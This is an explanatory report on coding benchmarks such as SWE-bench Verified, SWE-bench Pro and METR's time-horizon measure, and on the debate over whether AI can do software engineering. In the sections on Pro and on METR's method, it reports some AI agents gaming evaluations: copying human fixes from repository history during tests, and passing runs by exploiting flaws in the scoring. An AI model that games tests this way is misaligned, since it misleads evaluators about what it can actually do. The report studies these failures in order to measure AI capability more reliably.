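# Coding benchmarks and the dispute over whether AI can do software engineering

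## What is the dispute about, and why is it about coding?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets researchers compare AI systems. In a coding benchmark, the tasks are pieces of software work, such as fixing a bug in an existing program. Scores on these tests have risen steeply. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave language models real problem reports from open-source projects, and the best model resolved 1.96% of them. Scores on a later version of the test rose from 40% to over 80% within a year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

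People disagree about how much AI systems help with paid software work, and about whether AI that can program will go on to develop better AI. Few dispute that the systems' benchmark scores rose.

### One job, from bug report to merged change

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone submits an empty search. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides from August 2026, uses this bug as an example. An ordinary fix goes as follows.

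A user writes an issue, a report on the project's web page that describes a fault or asks for a feature. Someone on the project has to decide whether the fault is real, whether it matters, and what the program should do instead. A developer then opens the repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. The repositories in Jimenez and colleagues' collection average about 438,000 lines of code in 3,010 files, while the accepted fixes changed about 33 lines on average, so finding the right place can take longer than making the edit.

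The developer works on a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and produces a patch, which is a list of lines to add and delete. Small programs called automated tests then run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. A careful developer adds at least one new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The older tests must still pass too, because a fix for empty searches is no use if it breaks ordinary searches.

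Then the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code that is reviewed before being merged into the main version. On GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source code, colleagues comment on specific lines, automated checks run and the author revises, as GitHub's *About pull requests* describes. A maintainer decides which changes enter the project. Under the *Project Roles* of OpenStreetMap, a free mapping project, anyone may review a pull request but only maintainers may merge it. Maintainers also sort incoming issues and mentor newcomers, according to The Turing Way's *Maintainers and Reviewers on GitHub*.

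### The part a coding agent does

A coding agent can do the whole middle of this job. It is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands in a loop. As *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop, the surrounding software sends the model the task description, then scans its reply for instructions to use a tool, such as opening a file or running the tests. The software carries out those instructions, sometimes after asking the user's permission, and sends the whole exchange back to the model with the results. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. In UT Austin's example, one short request to fix the empty search sets off six commands: a text search of the repository, two test runs, a listing of the changes so far and two automatic code checks.

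The model itself only writes text. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its working loop. A basic scaffold is small, and the central loop of the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) takes 18 lines of code. But better scaffolds make a large difference. UT Austin cites an experiment in which the software company LangChain kept the model fixed, improved the scaffold, and raised its score on a test of 89 command-line tasks from 52.8 to 66.5. The biggest single gain came from requiring the agent to run its checks, because it had previously stopped after rereading its own code and deciding it was fine.

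Researchers disagree about how much of a score to credit to the scaffold. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, concluded that it matters as much as the model, while Robbes and colleagues call the model the biggest contributor. The two effects are hard to separate because, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes, earlier studies paired different agents with different models. Either way, a benchmark score measures a model and a scaffold together, so a ten-point gap between two models in different scaffolds may have little to do with the models.

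People are left mostly with deciding what the software should do and approving the changes. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer can assign an issue to GitHub's own agent, which then studies the repository, edits a branch, runs the tests and can open the pull request. The agent works on one repository at a time and for at most 59 minutes. A project can set it to start automatically whenever a user opens an issue, but somebody still has to say what correct behaviour would be. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a person other than the developer who requested the work must approve the change before it is merged. *The End of Code Review* (2026) disputes the need for this step, arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection.

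### Four claims that sound alike

"AI can code" may mean any of four things, and people often offer evidence for one of them as though it supported another.

The weakest claim is that AI can write code. A working program is enough to prove it, and adoption suggests that developers find the output usable. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as settings files and co-author lines, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

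A stronger claim is that AI can finish a set task alone. Most coding benchmarks for agents measure this by giving the agent a description and a repository, offering no help, and running tests to decide whether the result works. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, tasks depend on other tasks, the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. A high score therefore supports the claim for tasks like those in the test, but showing how far it holds for other tasks requires separate evidence.

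Whether AI makes developers faster is a separate question. An agent can finish a task alone and still take more of its user's time than it saves, because the user has to write the request, wait, and check the result. Benchmark scores don't include that time. Measuring the effect on speed requires comparing similar work with and without AI, ideally with access to AI assigned at random. Such experiments have found both speedups and slowdowns. Robbes and colleagues cite one in which programmers built a small web server 55% faster with GitHub's Copilot, and the 2025 slowdown trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI. The 55% gain came from an early tool that mainly suggested the next lines of code, so a tool can make developers faster without working autonomously.

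The largest claim is that AI can do a software engineer's whole job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to making it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he said that models might be six to 12 months from doing "most, maybe all" of engineers' work end to end (Outlook Business, *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, 'Agentic Engineering' is the Future*). That would be by January 2027.

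Judging a claim that large requires knowing what the job consists of. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers about how they had spent the previous week. They reported spending about 11% of it coding, 12% on meetings and other communication, and 9% debugging. Only 8% of invited developers replied, and the company was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact shares deserve little weight. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports that a group of 21 developers spent 29% of the week writing code. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a figure above 60%, from a study that also counted debugging and tidying up existing code as coding.

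The definition affects how much time AI could save. If AI did all the coding instantly and the rest of the week stayed the same, engineers would gain about half a day if coding took up 11% of their week and three days if it took up 60%. But the rest of the week may change too, because agents also debug and write documentation, and engineers take on the new work of checking what the agents produce. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) cites a study that followed professional developers over time, in which 82% reported spending less time writing code as their work moved toward checking and correction.

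*Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work* (2026) argues that automating the writing of code does not automate software engineering, whose hardest problems are understanding, coordination and judgment. That is a good reason not to infer from a coding score that AI can do the whole job. But it does not show that AI will fail at the other parts, which need their own tests.

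Hiring forecasts offer another kind of evidence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projected 15% growth in these jobs from 2024 to 2034. A later edition projects 10% from 2025 to 2035, still much faster than the average occupation. Actual hiring, however, depends on interest rates and company finances as well as on AI.

### Why coding became the central case

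The dispute is about coding partly because of the money involved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million developers and testers in the US in 2024, with median pay of $131,450. Multiplying the two gives a rough wage bill of $250 billion a year, a large market for any company whose product can do some of the work.

Software is also unusually easy to mark. According to Anthropic, the test for a coding agent is whether the code runs and the tests pass. A research report has no such check, since experts may disagree about whether it is thorough or even correct. Easy marking helps at least as much with training as with measurement. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. Each attempt needs a score, which a set of tests can supply automatically. Developers can therefore improve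 their models quickly at coding and show that they have done so. But tests catch only what somebody thought to test, and Brand and Denain note that a patch can pass them all and still introduce a new fault.

AI companies also use this skill themselves. AI researchers do much of their work in code, writing the programs that prepare data, train models and measure the results. Terminal-Bench, which Anthropic describes as a test of complete technical tasks, already includes training a machine-learning model as well as building the core of an operating system. Progress on such a test is progress in both a commercial skill and a part of AI research, so people with quite different concerns follow the same scores.

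### Who is arguing

Two nonprofit organisations, METR and Epoch AI, supply much of the evidence. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It accepts donations but no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. METR says it is concerned about AI risk, but its results do not all support the same conclusion. It publishes a well-known chart of the length of tasks that agents can complete, which Lee credits with much of the impression that progress is speeding up, and it also ran the slowdown trial. Epoch AI, which began in 2021 as a group of volunteers, collects data on AI and tests new models independently. Its *Making sense of AI* describes the organisation's perspective as neutral.

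Accelerationists hold that the world should develop AI faster. Some belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that dates from 2022. The label e/acc fits only those who claim it. The physicist Guillaume Verdon wrote one of the movement's early texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, under the pseudonym beff. The text calls for speeding up the growth of intelligence and civilisation, and for trusting market competition over control from above. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI poses severe risks that call for precautions or restraint. Many fear that people could lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

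Sceptics of AI's abilities form a third group. They are easy to confuse with accelerationists because both may dismiss warnings of catastrophe. But accelerationists typically want faster progress because they expect AI to be powerful, whereas sceptics doubt that it is as powerful as the scores suggest, and may favour strict regulation or none. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, hold a related view that fits neither group neatly. They grant that AI has come furthest in software. But they say the job consists of deciding what to build, building it and delivering it, and that AI shortens only the building. They argue that greater capability alone will not automate the rest.

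There are two competing interpretations of this record. One treats coding agents as a productivity tool that makes software cheaper to produce. On this view, their effects will show up in output and hiring, as those of earlier tools did, as fast as firms can change their habits. Accelerationists and sceptics can both hold this view, though accelerationists expect large gains and sceptics expect small ones. Many safety advocates instead see coding as the first large part of AI research that machines can take over, and think that AI that speeds up the research may help to produce its own more capable successors.

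An agent could be an ordinary tool in a bank's software department and also speed up work in an AI laboratory, so the readings are partly compatible. They differ on whether skill at predefined programming tasks carries over to the rest of research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting their results, and on how much faster AI development would go if only the coding sped up.

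## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and why did OpenAI stop reporting it?

SWE-bench, the collection of real problem reports that Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, became the usual test of coding agents. For about 18 months, AI companies routinely reported scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, when they released new models. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By then the best models passed about four-fifths of the tasks. OpenAI argued that faults in the test caused many of the remaining failures, and that models passed some tasks from memory.

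### Building and marking a task

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each fix and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch. To count as solving the task, the patch must pass every test in two sets. Fail-to-pass tests, like the new test for empty searches, check that the fault is gone, and pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else has broken. The model never sees the tests, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

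Hiding the tests stops a model from writing code that satisfies them and does nothing else. But the tests came with one developer's fix and may check details of it that the issue never mentioned, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the software ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project's developers had chosen during a discussion of their fix, which the model couldn't see.

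### From 2% to 81%

The first scores were low partly because the models were not yet working as agents. A keyword search chose which files to show the model, which then wrote a patch without being able to explore the code. At one of the text limits that Jimenez and colleagues tried, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. But even when the researchers gave Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, exactly the files that the human fix had changed, its score rose only from 1.96% to 4.8%.

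By August 2024 the leading agents resolved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI, which used the test to track severe risks from its own models, suspected that this score understated its models' abilities. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

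OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the tasks in Verified, compared with 16% in the original set. Some of that gain could have come from easier tasks, since the reviewers expected fewer than 10% of the tasks in Verified to take an engineer over an hour, compared with about 22% in the original set. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

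Scores on Verified passed 70% in 2025. In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 announcement, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks.

An 81% score mostly reflects small repairs. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers rated 39% of the Verified tasks as taking under 15 minutes, another 52% as taking under an hour, and only three of the 500 as taking more than four hours. Those estimates may be low. When METR had engineers try four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project, Django, a tool for building websites. Half of all the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain still thought that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium faults in Python projects without help. That skill is useful but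 much narrower than software engineering.

### What OpenAI found in the hard tasks

To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the Verified tasks and picked out 138 that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a narrow test, which passes only if the fix is written in a particular way. One example is from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram-drawing feature use the type labels that programmers attach to their variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that draws the diagrams correctly still fails if its function has a different name.

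Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for things the task description leaves out. One task from sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, describes a single fault in a root-finding function, which misses the root zero in certain cases. The original pull request fixed that fault and two others, and its tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted problems.

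The 59.4% figure is easy to misread. OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so they are the likeliest place in the whole set to find bad questions. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks rejected correct work, a model that solved everything properly would score about 41%, and 80.9% would be very hard to explain. The calculation that the audit does support is this:

- 59.4% of 138 tasks is about 82 flawed tasks.
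- 82 of 500 is about 16% of the whole set.
- The other 418 tasks are about 84%.

So a model that solved every task correctly from the description alone, and never happened to match a hidden detail, would score roughly 84%. The best model scored 80.9%, about 13 tasks short of that. Two models a couple of points apart in this range differ by about ten tasks, and the difference may depend on which one happened to use the right function name. The test is therefore close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best models.

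Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the public leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave about 6% of the set, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gave 10%. They meant their judgments to be strict enough to give an upper bound, but OpenAI's 16% is well above it, probably because OpenAI examined more than three times as many tasks, with several engineers on each. Most of the set is sound by either estimate, but a 16% error rate matters far more when models score 80% than it did when they scored 33%.

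### Answers the models had already seen

Models also passed tasks they should have failed, which flawed tests can't explain. OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. They are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task test, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

In one case OpenAI describes, from Django, the hidden tests require a new option called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1, and decided to include it. A developer who knew Django well might have remembered this too, but such knowledge would not help with a company's private code, and recalling it is little evidence of whether the model could have worked out the fix itself.

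Contamination is a model's exposure during training to a test's problems or answers. The tasks in SWE-bench come from public projects whose issues, fixes and release notes are all online, where AI companies gather training data. To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details that they could only have memorized in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from a fragment of the task description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from the code that one fix had changed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the substance of the description and the exact lines of the fix.

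GPT-5 had access to the answers during this exercise, so OpenAI used a separate model to check that it had not revealed them. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. However, OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered. It also says that models did better on problems they had seen, but not by how much. OpenAI competes with the makers of the other two models, but it implicated its own model first.

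Contamination probably grew over time. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after the start of 2023 and found that most models performed about equally well on both. Claude 2, for example, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. The tasks then stayed the same for years while developers trained new models on more recent copies of the web.

Scores on Verified have risen past 84%. A table of companies' published results in R&D World (2026) lists 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, from June. A model that scores 95.5% fails about 22 tasks. Even if all of those were among the 82 that OpenAI's audit implies are flawed, the model passed about 60 others whose tests supposedly reject correct work. Memory is the obvious explanation and probably accounts for some of these passes, but a model can also pass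 a flawed test without having seen the answer. OpenAI concedes that a model might think of adding `get_annotation` unprompted, and a more capable model may be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done.

Anthropic tried to measure how much memorisation contributed to the scores. According to notes on the company's report, an auditing program built on Claude estimated the probability that each patch was memorised, ignoring any resemblance to the human fix that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Anthropic then recalculated the scores with stricter and looser filters for suspect answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, from the same notes, describes some signs of memorisation, but Mythos Preview kept a large lead at every filter setting. This is decent evidence that the newer model was better, but weaker evidence for the figure of 93.9%, because this kind of auditor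 can detect only memorisation that leaves a visible trace in the code.

### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) aimed for tasks that were harder and less familiar to models. They took public code only from projects under licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. They also bought private code from startups. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: 731 are public, 276 come from the startups, and 858 are held back by Scale to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public set.

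Every SWE-bench Pro task requires changing at least ten lines, and the average fix changes 107 lines across four files. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent the pylint problem by adding written requirements to each task. One task asks for a way to fetch book details from Google Books when Amazon has none, and its requirements name the function that the hidden tests use.

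Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but some of it may reflect the model's trouble interpreting vague requests, which engineers also have to do. The experiment can't separate the two causes.

The score that drew attention was even lower. The summary in the first version of Deng and colleagues' paper gave GPT-5 the best result, 23.3%, when top models were scoring over 70% on Verified. A large part of that drop came from a limit of $2 and 50 turns per task, rather than from the more realistic tasks. With the limits relaxed, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 41.8% on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, compared with 25.9% at the same setting under the limits.

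Scores were lower on the startups' private code, with Claude Opus 4.1 falling from 22.7% to 17.8%. The models may have done worse because the code was unfamiliar, but the private projects may also be harder.

When OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, its probes had already found some contamination there, but much less than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Others also adopted Pro, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the center uses the benchmark to track progress. Meanwhile, the best reported score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

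OpenAI then also audited Pro and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five experienced engineers independently reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, less than five months after the original advice.

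Unlike the 59.4% for Verified, this 30% is a share of a whole set of tasks. By OpenAI's counts, Pro has nearly twice as large a share of bad tasks as the test it was supposed to replace. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task from the Open Library project in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

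### Errors in both directions

OpenAI's audit of Verified began with tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to find mainly faults that lower scores. The audit of Pro also found faults that raise scores. Some tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. OpenAI's engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the AI agents found it in 4.1%.

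Without those tasks, the broken ones make up roughly 23% to 25% of the public set, and most of them may reject correct solutions. By the same reasoning as for Verified, a model that doesn't cheat should score at most about 75% to 77%. Anthropic reported 80.3% for Mythos 5, which is already above that range.

An agent can also find the answer during the test itself. If testers leave later changes in the repository's history, the agent can look up the human fix and copy it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 after finding that some models had done this. Testers can easily prevent such copying. In its own runs of Verified, Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific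 AI model, describes altering Pro's official files for the same reason. Without such precautions, a score may partly measure how well an agent finds existing fixes.

Both sides of the argument can fairly cite these flaws. Sceptics can point out that models remember answers, copy them from the record and get credit for unfinished work, while people more impressed by AI can reply that the tests reject correct patches and that tight budgets held models back. False failures are easier to count than remembered answers, because an engineer can read a test and see that it is unfair, but can't as easily tell whether a model worked out the right answer or remembered it. Without good estimates of both false failures and remembered answers, nobody can say whether a particular score is too high or too low.

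Still, the flaws can't explain the whole rise in scores since 2023. Most of the Verified tasks passed two rounds of review, and 2023 models resolved almost none of the original set even when given the right files.

### What developers report now

In late 2026 the best score on Pro differed by source. Scale Labs runs the models itself, and Muse Spark 1.1 led its leaderboard at 61.5%, plus or minus about three points. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from a company that sells tools for coding agents, compares this with the 89.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the gap arises because Scale had not listed the newest Claude models, but the set-up also affects scores. OpenAI reported 58.6% for GPT-5.5, while the same model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder.

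Developers have largely stopped reporting SWE-bench scores. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines which coding tests appeared in the reports on three leading models of autumn 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. None of the reports used Verified, and only the one on Opus 5.5 still used Pro. All three used Terminal-Bench, now a set of 66 command-line tasks, and DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 projects.

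DeepSWE was designed to avoid the failures of earlier benchmarks. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch, so no fix exists online for a model to remember or copy, and the tests check what the software does, whatever the functions are called. Its solutions need around 5.5 times as much code as Pro's, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. Two of the three reports also used FrontierCode, whose 150 tasks come from the maintainers of the projects they involve. FrontierCode grades a patch on whether it works, and also on its tests, scope and fit with the project's conventions.

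The choice of test can change the models' scores and even their ranking. The table shows results from mid-2026 for three models. R&D World collected the Verified and Pro scores. The DeepSWE scores come from *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, and the FrontierCode scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A dash marks a score that these sources do not give.

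| Model | Verified | Pro | DeepSWE | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% | – | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% | 58% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% | 70% | – |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by about 11 points on SWE-bench Pro but trails it by 12 on DeepSWE. Fable 5 passes 95% of one test and 29% of another. Different scaffolds may explain part of these gaps, but someone could still cite a credible score to argue either that AI has mastered coding or that it is still poor at it.

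Even with cleaner tests, benchmarks made of set tasks will not cover an engineer's whole job. Berndt and colleagues examined how eight benchmarks are scored and found that seven report a pass rate. They argue that a pass rate alone does not show that an agent can design or maintain a system.

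## What is METR's time horizon, and how far can it be trusted?

An AI agent's 50% time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which the agent has an even chance of succeeding. Time horizons have no upper limit, whereas pass rates stop at 100% and become less useful as models approach it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour.

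METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates, and the chart has become famous outside AI research. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying it for signs of a slowdown and AI companies competing for the highest score. Yet the chart is based on a few hundred tasks and the results of people METR hired to attempt them.

### Timing people, then testing agents

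The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark every task. The shortest take a person about a second. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longest, which is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates when they arrive from different time zones in different currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and human experts take an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to finish, according to METR's data.

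METR first measures how long its tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.

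Next, METR staff choose a scaffold by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model with that scaffold on each real task several times, usually six to eight, and each run either passes or fails. Software and staff look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and reviewers decide whether to re-mark them.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

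$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length in human time, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope, $\beta$, controls how quickly success falls as tasks lengthen. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two is the same size step as going from one hour to two.

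For each model separately, METR finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar problems, and METR gives these less weight so that variations on one problem don't dominate the result. A task in a family of four, for example, counts half as much as a task on its own. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

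$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR publishes the horizons at 50% and 80%.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A model with a two-hour horizon may work for less than two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a person would build up by trial and error.

A long task also differs from a long list of short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

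A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's job for a day, because the people METR timed had never seen the projects before. Their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code may be much faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates of the difference run as high as tenfold.

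The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again on the same task would therefore often have produced the same result, and much of the uncertainty was about which tasks suited the model.

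### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

METR's first published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 3 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

- At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/0.8 − 1, which is one quarter. So 63 = 870 × (1/4)^(1/β).
- Taking logarithms, β = ln 4 ÷ ln(870/63), which is about 0.53.
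- At 95%, the term in brackets is 1/19. So the horizon is 870 × (1/19)^(1/0.53), or a little over three minutes.
- At 99%, the same calculation gives about nine seconds.

A slope of 0.53 is shallow, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.4. The two published numbers therefore imply that Opus 4.6 has a 37% chance of completing a task that takes a person a full 40-hour week, but fails one in 20 tasks that take a person three minutes.

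METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it considers such figures unreliable. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were broken and counted as a failure, a model could reach 99% only by solving all the others.

The logistic curve also fits very short tasks poorly. It predicts near-certain success on them, but models sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one.

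A METR researcher's March 2026 analysis of the method shows how strong this effect is. By then a correction had lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 12 hours. The researcher changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better record than its real one. Its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The three-minute figure for 95% is therefore weak evidence of how often Opus 4.6 would fail a real three-minute job.

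### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. Lee reports from METR's chart that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. The horizon reached four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and about three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025.

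METR compared this steady doubling with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that doubles faster and faster, and found that steady doubling matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better. METR rejects an S-shaped path, on which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But as METR points out, the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling, so we can't tell from the data how long the growth will last.

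In January 2026 METR revised the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how the revision changed the 50% horizons of four models. The last column gives the range METR considers plausible for each new estimate.

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Range, new tasks |
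|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The older model's horizon fell and the newer ones' rose, which made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The estimate for the period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the early part of that trend still used the old figures.

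The difference came mainly from the new tasks and from chance, and relatively little of it from METR's changes to the software that runs the tests. METR concedes that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably follow a slightly different pattern of difficulty. A doubling time therefore describes progress on a particular collection of tasks, and a reasonable change to that collection altered the doubling time by a fifth.

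On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. It had penalized steep slopes, a common way to keep a curve from following random variation too closely, but the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too high. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to 12.

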